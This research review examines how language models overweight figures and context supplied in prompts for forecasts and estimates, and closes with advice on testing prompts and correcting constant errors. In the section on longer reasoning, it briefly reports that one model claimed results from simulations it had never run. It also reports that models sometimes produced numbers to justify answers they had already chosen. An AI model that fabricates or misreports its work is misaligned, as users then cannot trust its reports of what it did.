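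To rule out anchoring, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the source with impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of cases, compared with 7% to 36% when the same source gave only a figure. The statistics therefore made the models favor the source itself, and the effect wasn't simply anchoring on its number.

All six models identified the customer survey's impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the survey on its own. In the conversation, Sonnet called the margin suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the suspect source's 49% and far from the other sources' figures of about 82%. The marketing example is weaker evidence that models use information they can recognize as flawed, because they rarely spotted its flaw even in isolation.

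These results suggest that models overweight information partly because they misjudge its credibility. They seem to judge the strength of evidence by the style of the claim. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn this from training text, in which technical language usually accompanies sound numbers, but they didn't test that explanation. Misjudged credibility also fits the earlier finding that models rely more on ordered labels than on arbitrary codes, since in both cases the model's response depends on how the information looks.

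### Exaggerated links in the model's memory

A model may also overweight a fact because it has learned too strong a link between that fact and the target. For example, it might overestimate how closely people's guesses about climate action follow actual willingness. It would then give too much weight to willingness, but a number from a slot machine should not affect its prediction. The size of the error should also vary from fact to fact, as it did when simulated survey respondents relied far too much on politics and too little on religion.

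Takagi and colleagues looked for such links in the internal activity of their four models. They fitted a simple statistical formula to predict one attribute of a person or place from this activity, such as a place's area, then checked how well the same formula predicted another, such as population. Some attributes were more closely linked inside the models than in reality. In one case, a formula fitted to the year people began their careers predicted their birth years better than one fitted to birth years.

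That is suggestive, but the formula may pick up information that the model stores without using, or a general sense of "large" or "small" that many attributes share. Takagi and colleagues didn't test whether telling a model a place's area makes it change its population estimate too much, so the idea that stored links cause overweighting is a conjecture.

An exaggerated link would also explain only part of the errors in the climate study. It would explain why predictions rose too steeply with willingness, but most of GPT's and Gemini's error was constant across levels of willingness.

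### Training that rewards using the prompt

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it on examples of following instructions. If the second stage rewards using whatever the user supplies, the instruction-tuned model should give supplied figures more weight than the base model does.

Owusu and colleagues' experiment allows this comparison for irrelevant numbers. The table shows how far these numbers moved the average answer, as a percentage of the range of options. The last column is the share of questions on which low numbers moved the answer down and high numbers moved it up.

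| Model | Low number | High number | Both moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2 | +13.4 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14.1 | +20.2 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −3.5 | +4.2 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −6.3 | +2.3 | 58% |

Instruction tuning made Qwen's average shifts larger and had mixed effects on Llama's. In both families it made the expected pattern less common, so a smaller share of questions must account for most of the effect. It also partly changed which internal connections produced the effect. For low numbers, the top 5% of connections in base Qwen accounted for 92% of the effect, but connections selected from the tuned version accounted for only 29% of it when tested in the base model. These results cover two small model families and meaningless numbers, so they provide little evidence about how training affects the weight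 models give a relevant figure.

Other work suggests that instruction tuning can reduce reliance on supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes this to training on many examples that a model can answer without any text from the user. It proposes marking the examples that do depend on such text, so that the model learns when to use it. So the effect of instruction tuning probably depends on which examples developers choose.

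*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* identifies another way training could increase reliance on the prompt. Its experiments put eight documents before each training question and varied how many were useful. Models trained with eight useful documents later answered 3.7 to 7.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly from memory than models trained with no useful ones. This was true even when the test prompts contained eight irrelevant documents, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the difference. The models apparently learned less because they could use the documents to answer the training questions.

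A model with a poorer memory should rely more on what it reads, so giving that information more weight would be partly justified. The experiment also used factual questions and did not measure how much weight the model gave to supplied information. It supports the claim that useful documents in training make a model rely more on its prompt, but not that they make it overweight the information there.

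Pretraining may contribute more to this overweighting than instruction tuning does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining, instruction examples and chance on models' cognitive biases. As its title suggests, it found that the biases originate mainly in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. In Pradhan and Goley's study, later training made models respond more strongly to methodological language but didn't teach them to check the numbers. This is consistent with a tendency that begins in pretraining and that later training strengthens.

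### Assuming that a question contains only what matters

People normally mention a fact because they think it is relevant. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords has probably not picked the number at random, so a listener with no idea of the answer can reasonably shift their guess towards it. Models learn from text written by people, and exam questions in particular rarely include useless numbers, so models may have learned to assume that everything in a question matters.

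If models treat supplied information as relevant, an obviously random number should influence them less than one inside a question. Huang and colleagues' results for larger models fit this prediction, though the smallest models showed the opposite pattern. Treating supplied information as relevant would also explain why the models in Wu and Xiao's patient test relied on worthless fields, since medical records don't usually list meaningless measurements.

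The same idea predicts that telling a model a fact is irrelevant should reduce the fact's effect. But in Lyu and colleagues' study, a randomly chosen country moved forecasts just as far when the prompt said the country had no connection with the person. So the assumption can't be the only cause, unless models still make it when a prompt contradicts it.

A more direct experiment would vary how the information was selected. One prompt could say that an expert chose the facts, and another that software inserted every available field. If models give facts more weight because a person chose to mention them, the facts should affect predictions more in the expert version.

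### Counting the same information twice

If a model's training data included a poll's result, the model's own estimate already reflects it. When a user pastes that result into the prompt, the model may shift its estimate towards it again, as if it were new evidence.

The formula for overlapping errors in the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose the model's own estimate has a mean squared error of A = 100 and the poll's is B = 150. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the poll is 100 / 250, or 0.4. If the average product of their errors is C = 75, the best weight is (100 − 75) / (250 − 150), or 0.25, so a model that ignored the overlap would give the poll 1.6 times the right weight.

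Yet its predictions would hardly suffer. The typical error would be 9.8 points instead of the best possible 9.7, and still below the 10 points without the poll. Even if the poll contained only what the model already knew plus some noise (C = A), a weight of A / (A + B) would increase the error by

A²(B − A) / (A + B)²

This is at most one-eighth of A, when B is three times A, and would raise the typical error by only about 6%. Double counting therefore couldn't explain why GPT's error in the climate study rose by more than half unless the model also misjudged the figure's accuracy or ignored its offset.

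The closest experimental evidence concerns overlapping information within a prompt. As described earlier, Sonnet relied heavily on medical fields that correlated with a patient's risk but added almost no information beyond the other fields. By contrast, the models in Wang and Liu's study gave each piece of economic news less weight when several arrived together, as a forecaster who allowed for overlap would.

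Neither result shows what happens when the prompt repeats information from the training data. An experiment could test this by giving a model equally accurate figures published before and after its training cutoff. If models count known information twice, they should overweight the older figures more, because only those can already be part of the estimates they would make without the supplied figures.

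## Do stronger models or longer reasoning remove the problem?

In the climate experiment, the willingness figure made predictions more accurate for Claude and Llama and less accurate for GPT and Gemini. Because the experiment tested only one model from each developer, this difference could be due to the developer, the model's size, age or training, or how well the wording of the prompts happened to suit each model.

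Separating the explanations would require testing several models from each developer. Comparing small and large models of the same generation would show roughly how size affects the results, and comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would show the effect of later training. Repeating the tests with several prompts would show whether the ranking of the models depends on the wording. If models of similar size and age still differed between developers, that could fairly be called a family difference.

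*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) made several of these comparisons with 29 models from seven developers. In one test, the models saw the first 60 days of infections in simulated epidemics, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Each epidemic grew faster and faster until a public-health measure slowed it. More capable models, ranked by scores on standard benchmarks, made worse forecasts (a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy). When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models made better forecasts.

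A pattern like this could arise if one developer's models happened to be both strong and bad at the task. When Merrill and colleagues adjusted for the developer in a parallel test with a strategy game, the correlation strengthened from −0.51 to −0.76, and it was −0.80 among ten OpenAI models alone. They also tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the simulated epidemics, each with and without instruction tuning. Greater size and instruction tuning both increased the errors in the longest forecasts. Instruction tuning made the error at least ten times larger for 41% of the epidemics in the smaller model and 63% in the larger one.

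This resembles overweighting, because the stronger models projected the supplied trend further than it went. But the average scores are misleading about the typical forecast. In a test on real measles outbreaks, the true number of cases 16 weeks ahead was above the models' 90th percentile 79% of the time, rather than the expected 10%. Most forecasts were therefore too low, though the stronger models' forecasts were too low less often. Their worse average scores must come mainly from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform could end Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

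Telling the models what the data represented had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak changed the correlation between capability and accuracy from −0.49 to +0.39, so the stronger models used this information well. Identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference, although the models nearly always recognised the crisis when asked about it directly.

### Larger models and their own knowledge

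Larger models usually make more accurate estimates when they are given no figures to work from. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and supplied no figures. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model of the same generation.

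A model with better knowledge can still overweight supplied information. Because its own estimate is already more accurate, a smaller error in weighting a supplied figure is enough to make its prediction worse. The same information can therefore make a strong model less accurate even though it helps a weak one.

A small experiment by Hobor and colleagues seems to show this. They gave four models web search for 25 questions from each of four datasets. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, though that drop could be chance. The researchers suggest that searching interferes with models that already know the subject well. Gemini fits that description, but Sonnet doesn't, because its median percentage error on the full set of questions was slightly worse than GPT-5.2's at the same low reasoning setting.

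To weight a figure well, a model needs some measure of how reliable its own knowledge is. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found signs of this in larger models. They asked ten open models to compare pairs, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for each value. The models often chose the wrong answer even when their own figures implied the right one. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate values than some much bigger models, but did worse on the comparisons.

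The models relied partly on superficial cues, such as how famous each item was and which one the question mentioned first. The order of mention usually had the largest effect, although it has no bearing on which item is larger. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured.

Lehmann and colleagues tested three sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Models with 32 billion parameters were more likely to follow their own numerical estimates when those estimates were accurate, far apart, and changed little with the wording of the question. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not show this pattern. Comparing sizes within a model family gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing one model per developer. However, the study tested when models rely on their own knowledge, without giving them any figures that could compete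 with it.

Model size also doesn't explain every difference between models. On the probability questions described earlier, Atwell and colleagues found that Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed Bayes' rule about as closely as Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral 7B did worse on average than two smaller Llama models.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Most of these models are now old. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent ones: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The models predicted how a proposed change to a machine-learning program would affect its score. In one case, the change was to add a second predictor and average its results with the first predictor's, which lowered the program's error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

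Language models proposed 288 such ideas for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half the ideas were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that the results would include both gains and losses. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas, mostly because of failed runs or unusable predictions, and compared the predictions for the other 269 with the actual results. To combine the eight tasks, they measured changes relative to the usual spread of results on each task.

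Every prompt described the task and included the current program, its score and the idea. The researchers then varied how much else the models saw:

- only the idea
- the idea and the exact changes to the code
- the idea, the code changes, a description of the data and its first 20 rows

Opus, Fable and Astra predicted less accurately without the code changes. The data description helped only Opus, and neither addition had much effect on Kimi or GLM. Opus and Fable are both Claude models, so Anthropic's models don't all benefit from the data description.

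The apparent difference between models may not be real. Most of the changes were within the error bars, and only Opus's overall gain from the shortest prompt to the longest was clearly larger than the noise. Showing that Opus gained more than Fable would require testing the difference between their gains. Extra context seems to have done little harm here, even to the weaker models.

### Did the models underestimate the changes?

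Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. They fitted a line to the predictions plotted against the outcomes, and its slope was well below 1 for every model. For Opus the slope was 0.61, so an actual change of 2 units corresponded to a predicted change of about 1.2.

But a perfectly sensible forecaster with limited knowledge would also have a slope below 1. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a part that the forecaster can foresee, either +1 or −1, and an unpredictable part, also +1 or −1. The four equally likely cases are:

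| Foreseeable part | Unpredictable part | Outcome | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

When the outcome is +2, the best prediction is only +1, so the slope of predictions on outcomes is 0.5. The forecaster seems to underestimate large changes by half because those changes are partly luck. When the prediction is +1, the average outcome is also +1, so the calibration slope (the slope of outcomes on predictions) is 1. No other predictions based on the same knowledge would be more accurate.

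Suppose the forecaster predicts +1.25 and −1.25 instead. The slope of predictions on outcomes rises to 0.625, which looks like an improvement, but the calibration slope falls to 0.8 because the predictions are a quarter too large. Both slopes are close to those for Opus.

The calibration slopes in the last column are not in the paper. They were calculated from its published figures by dividing R², the share of variation explained, by the slope of predictions on outcomes. R² is the squared covariance of predictions and outcomes divided by the product of their variances, and the slope of predictions on outcomes is the covariance divided by the variance of the outcomes. Dividing the first by the second leaves the covariance divided by the variance of the predictions, which is the calibration slope.

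| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five calibration slopes are below 1, so the predictions were more spread out than their accuracy justified. The published slopes seem to show the opposite. Shrinking the predictions towards zero, by about a fifth for Opus and a third for Astra, would be the best remedy. Making them larger, as the paper's conclusion might suggest, would increase the errors.

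Noise in the results doesn't change this conclusion. The researchers ran each idea only once, so some of each measured change was due to chance. This noise lowers R² and the slope of predictions on outcomes, but on average it doesn't change the calibration slope.

The calibration slopes are rough, since they come from rounded figures and have no error bars. They also don't show why the predictions were so spread out. The models may have given too much weight to some feature of the ideas or the code, but random variation in their answers would also spread the predictions out. Averaging several answers to each question would help to distinguish these explanations.

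Overly extreme predictions reduced accuracy modestly. If average errors were near zero, shrinking the predictions by the best amount would have reduced the mean squared error by about 5% for Opus and 12% for Astra. The stronger models were much better at predicting which ideas would work, but they were not reliably better at adjusting their predictions for uncertainty. GLM had a slightly better calibration slope than Astra, even though its R² was less than half as high.

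### Background chosen by experts

Background information helped every model in another study of experimental outcomes. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question required a number, a choice among several options, or an explanation. Without web search, the models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%.

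Adding background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, with gains of 1.2 to 5.8 points depending on the model. The experts took many of the facts from earlier papers that the experimenters had cited. They also knew each experiment's result, which may have influenced which facts they considered relevant. A user who adds background before the result is known might gain less.

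The models already knew most of these facts. When Sehwag and colleagues turned the facts into questions, every model could answer more than 70% of them. Removing the facts that a model already knew usually lowered its accuracy. Models may still count familiar information twice, but here restating familiar facts did more good than harm, perhaps because it drew attention to the relevant ones.

The models were better at using relevant facts than at choosing them. Background they wrote for themselves usually made their predictions worse than no background, and adding it to background written by experts rarely helped.

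The models' predictability ratings were also a poor guide to their accuracy. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating. Recalling a river's length is very different from predicting a new experiment, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger models can distinguish their reliable numbers from their unreliable ones.

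### When longer reasoning helps

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning they do. In the machine-learning study, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra. It made little difference for Kimi and GLM.

The error bars at different settings overlap. For Opus, a standard approximation based on 269 ideas gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.44 at the lowest setting and 0.40 to 0.57 at the highest. These intervals were calculated for this report, and the paper's own may differ somewhat. But the models predicted the same ideas at every setting, so testing the gain directly is more sensitive than comparing separate intervals. By that test, the gain was clearly above zero for Astra and nearly so for Opus. Bansal and colleagues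 report slopes only for the highest setting, so it is unclear whether reasoning also made the predictions less extreme.

Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning when models estimated population statistics. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort, but most other models changed much less. Some comparisons between effort settings are also unfair, because a model did not always answer the same questions at each setting. At low effort, DeepSeek's model failed to give a usable answer to 89% of the questions, usually because it had used up its allowance on reasoning, and it did well on the few it did answer.

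The benefit can be much larger when the prompt contains all the information needed to work out the right weights. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used eight invented classes of protein and six invented laboratory tests. The models had to update the probability of each class after each test. They were given the starting probabilities and exactly how the test results depended on the class, so each update had a single correct answer.

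Without reasoning, five open models ended up giving the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did. The three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the correct probabilities once the researchers turned it on, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal reasoner did. Differences in developer, size or age can't explain the improvement, because the researchers tested the same models with and without reasoning.

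Reasoning alone was not enough in a harder version, in which the correct probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified computer simulation as the method it needed, but then reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answers.

Reasoning had a smaller effect on the river comparisons. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points and made their choices agree more often with their own numbers, but many choices still contradicted those numbers. The models sometimes seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Extra reasoning also barely changed the long-range measles forecasts of three strong models that Merrill and colleagues retested.

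### When longer reasoning hurts

Longer reasoning can also make a model put more weight on less predictive facts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to predict the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as study hours, sleep hours and stress levels. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and several other facts had little or none.

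Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed hours of study. As Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning, the predictions followed hours of study less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and the errors grew. All these facts were in the prompt from the start, so the extra reasoning changed only how the model weighted them. However, this evidence comes from correlations between the facts and the predictions. The researchers did not change one fact at a time, which would have measured the weights directly.

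The effect of longer reasoning varied among models from the same developer. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 less accurate but had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Among OpenAI's models, o3-mini became less accurate, while o3 and o4-mini showed no clear trend. Qwen3 32B became more accurate. A ranking of developers based on one model from each could therefore change depending on which models were chosen.

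When the models decided how long to reason, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini clearly did worse in their longer answers than in their shorter answers to the same question. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on how a prompt asks for more reasoning.

Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their real grades reduced the errors of all nine models. It also largely removed the harm from longer reasoning, since accuracy then hardly changed with reasoning length for eight of the nine. The models appear to have used the grades of similar students as a guide.

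The protein and grade experiments may therefore be compatible. If the prompt contains good evidence about how much each fact matters, such as the protein descriptions or the example students, reasoning gives a model time to use it. Without such evidence, the model must rely on its own assumptions, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to find a plausible role for a weak fact. This is a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

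Longer reasoning seems more likely to reduce accuracy when the prompt contains irrelevant material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared shorter and longer answers to the same questions on four benchmarks, none of them about numerical forecasting. With clean prompts, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With misleading passages added, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. Length may be an effect of the errors as well as a cause, because a model already misled by a passage is likely to write more about it.

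## How should prompts for forecasts and estimates be built?

Using a stronger model or longer reasoning doesn't reliably correct how much weight the model gives to supplied information, so users have to check whether a piece of information improves their predictions. They can do this with cases whose answers they already know. For example, someone who wants to predict the average guess about climate action in an unsurveyed country can first test prompts on countries where Gallup has asked the question.

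A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Collect known cases, preferably too recent for the model's training data, and set some aside for a final check. If the model has memorized the answers, its own estimates will look better than they will on new cases, and supplied information will look less useful.
2. Ask the bare question and record the model's own estimate for each case. Without it, there is no way to tell whether an input helped. Averaging several answers removes some random variation. In tests by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts from the same system lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114.
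3. Record the errors of simple rules, such as copying the supplied figure or giving the same answer every time. A model can improve with a market price in the prompt and still do worse than the price.
4. Add one input at a time and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Record the average error with its sign as well as the MAE, because a constant error may be easy to subtract.
5. Keep an input only if the error falls by more than chance would explain. Then remove each remaining input from the full prompt in turn, since an input that helps on its own may do harm alongside others, or the reverse.
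6. Try the chosen prompt on the cases set aside. The best of many prompts usually owes part of its success to luck.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model changes. The same figure helped Claude and hurt GPT in the climate study, and developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Powdthavee and Geiger list such updates among the reasons why identical prompts didn't always produce identical answers, even at the models' most predictable setting.

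A useful extra check is to give each case a figure from another case. If the wrong figures improve accuracy as much as the right ones, the improvement doesn't come from information about the individual case.

### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases depends on how large an improvement the user wants to detect and how much it varies from case to case. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

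n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / d)² = 7.84 × (SD / d)²

Here d is the average difference in error between two prompts, and SD is the standard deviation of that difference across cases. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, provide realistic values. One of their prompts asked models to consider the base rate first. It lowered the Brier score by 0.016 on average compared with a minimal prompt, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.106. Detecting an improvement of that size would take

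7.84 × (0.106 / 0.016)² ≈ 344 questions

Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many questions, while detecting a difference of 0.05 would take only about 35. These have to be separate questions. Asking four models the same 100 questions produces 400 forecasts, but one surprising outcome can worsen the scores of all four forecasts on that question.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many countries the climate study needed. If a model's errors with and without the willingness figure were unrelated, the published intervals imply that about 32 countries would have been enough to detect GPT's deterioration of 4.8 points. Detecting Gemini's deterioration of 1.9 points would have required about 345, more than exist. Both numbers would be lower if the two sets of errors were positively correlated, as they probably were.

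### Explaining the figure to the model

If a figure helps less than it should, the user can try to correct its weight by telling the model how the figure relates to the target. The climate prompts included a reminder that willingness was not the target, but did not include the usual gap between the two. It might be more useful to add that average guesses in other countries were about 29 points below actual willingness. Nobody seems to have tested this on these data.

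Results from other tasks suggest that precise explanations work better than general ones. When Wu and Xiao stated the exact scoring rule, Sonnet stopped relying on worthless medical fields. But in the study by Lyu and colleagues, a warning that a country had no connection with the person had no effect.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that a warning of this kind also did not stop Qwen3 8B from relying on the supplied numbers. The prompts gave numbers that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 and attributed them to an unrelated random-number generator, yet the numbers had a weight of about 0.95 in Qwen's estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were barely affected, but GPT could already answer many of the questions correctly, which makes a random number less likely to change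 its estimates.

A user who doesn't know the exact relation can show it with solved examples. These corrected the effect of misleading features in the student-grade experiment, but adding more examples doesn't always help. *Robustness is Important* tested GPT-4o mini on learning how ten numbers combine to produce an eleventh, and reports a mean absolute error of 0.92 with 10 examples and 0.93 with either 20 or 500. Always guessing the average gave an error of 1.53, so the examples helped. But ordinary linear regression, fitted to 4,000 examples, had an error of only 0.08. Someone with hundreds of solved numerical cases should at least try a regression before pasting them into a prompt.

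### Asking for the base rate first

Forecasting manuals often recommend starting with the base rate, then adjusting for the particular case. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this advice along with 36 other changes to a minimal prompt. They used 100 ForecastBench questions and four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B.

No prompt was reliably better than the minimal one in the researchers' main analysis, which accounted for repeated questions and models. (The published table seems to correct for the number of tests twice, but correcting once leads to the same conclusion.) In a simple analysis, the base-rate prompt gave a slight improvement, as did a prompt that asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. Solved examples and warnings about overconfidence or anchoring made no clear difference.

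Two prompts clearly made forecasts less accurate. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.030, and telling them to propose, evaluate and select forecasts worsened it by 0.033. Both prompts also made forecasts more extreme. On average, forecasts were 13 percentage points from 50% with the minimal prompt and 20 points with the Bayesian prompt. This can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% without making them less accurate.

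Combining the more promising instructions didn't produce a reliable gain in a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. One elaborate prompt, written by superforecasters, worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

Jhang tried a stricter version of the same advice on newer models. The models were told to give a starting probability, then the shift justified by the evidence, then the final estimate, and not to copy percentages from the question. The problems were short stories in which Bayes' rule determines the right answer. Errors are in percentage points.

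| Model | Error, single answer | Error, starting probability first |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.3 | 27.5 |

The instructions helped one model and hurt at least two. A fifth model, gpt-oss-120b, was almost perfect with or without them. The test used only eight stories, each repeated with five answer scales, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the mixed results are a good reason to test the instructions on a given model before relying on them.

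### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging separate answers usually helps a little, but asking for several estimates in one reply may not. Jhang asked for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely the model considered it. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher both drove a lorry and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%, almost the same as its single estimate.

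Asking for five estimates did not reliably reduce bias. In one test, the prompt stated that an outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates there increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. The increase was the only effect in the first, preregistered part of the study that clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

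A later experiment with four other models separated the parts of the method. One task was to update a probability given evidence, and the other was to combine the success rates of two groups, which were sometimes stated as failure rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Request | Updating a probability | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
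| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking the models for several estimates made them worse at one task and better at the other. Asking them to weight those estimates increased the error on both. The request for weights must have made the estimates themselves worse, because averaging the same estimates with or without the weights changed the error by less than 0.1 points.

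Estimates in a single reply also differ from separate forecasts because the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes the later ones. Averaging the estimates won't remove a mistake they all share. Step-by-step arithmetic worked best on both tasks, but these prompts contained every number needed for an exact answer, unlike most forecasting questions.

### The layout of the data

Changes that seem cosmetic can affect predictions as much as a new input does. *Robustness is Important* changed only how data was presented to GPT-4o mini. Renaming variables from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the average error by 82% in one setting and by 2% to 40% in the other seven. Reversing the order of ten examples changed it by 34%. These are absolute changes, and some were improvements, but random variation between runs could not explain them.

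The answer scale also affects accuracy. When Jhang asked models for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, their errors were 7 to 12 points larger than on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

A user who adds an input and also turns sentences into bullet points can't tell which change affected the error. It is best to keep the layout the same while testing inputs, then repeat the final comparison in a second layout. If an input helps in only one layout, the improvement may disappear with the next small edit.

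### Subtracting a constant error

Adjusting the answers afterwards avoids the problem of wording, because the model never sees the correction. The climate figures show how this would work. With the full prompt, GPT's answers were about 13.3 points too high on average. To correct them, a user could

1. choose 25 countries at random,
2. calculate the average of GPT's answer minus the true average guess in those countries, and
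3. subtract this amount from GPT's answers for the other 100.

Twenty-five countries are enough for a decent estimate of the excess. The study's published intervals and correlation imply that GPT's errors varied between countries with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The average of 25 such errors has a standard error of 7 / √25, or 1.4 points, so the estimate would usually fall between 10.5 and 16 points.

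Powdthavee and Geiger do not report how much error would remain after such a correction. A rough calculation from their figures gives 5.7 points, compared with 13.2 before.

That would be a large improvement, but it doesn't make GPT worth using. Answering 41 for every country has an error of only 5.4 points, and a user with 25 known answers could estimate that average fairly well. The user could also fit a formula to those answers that predicts the average guess from willingness. Such a formula had an error of 4.0 points when fitted to all the countries. A corrected model should have to beat simple rules that use the same known answers.

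A constant correction also can't fix errors that vary by country. If GPT's answer were 15.4 points below willingness in every country, as it was on average, the correction would turn an overestimate of 8.7 points for Argentina into an underestimate of 4.6, and would still leave an overestimate of 15.6 for Guinea. Since the true gap is smaller in richer countries, a correction estimated only in rich countries would probably be too small elsewhere.

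### How much of the correction comes from the model?

Surveys offer a more formal version of this method. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, estimated average answers to three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They combined simulated answers from four small models with the real answers of 100 people:

estimate = λ × (average simulated answer of everyone else) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) for the 100 people

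The number λ is the weight on the simulation. At λ = 1, the formula subtracts the model's whole average error, and at λ = 0 it uses only the 100 real answers. The researchers also used the data to find the λ that made the estimate most precise. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Source of the simulated answers | No correction | λ = 1 | λ chosen from the data |
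|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic facts | 56% | 11% | 4% |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5% |
| Model trained on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Model trained on other survey questions | 86% | 19% | 3% |

The correction worked well, but mostly because of the 100 people's answers. With the chosen λ, the estimates were on average as precise as those from 101 to 107 real answers without a model. At λ = 1, they were only as precise as those from 57 to 68 real answers, because subtracting noisy predictions adds noise. A model has to predict individual answers fairly well before it adds much to a human sample.

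The method is appealing because its estimates remain valid even if the model is inaccurate, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains. Better models may also improve the estimates more. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o and found that its predictions sometimes improved estimates from an unrepresentative human sample.

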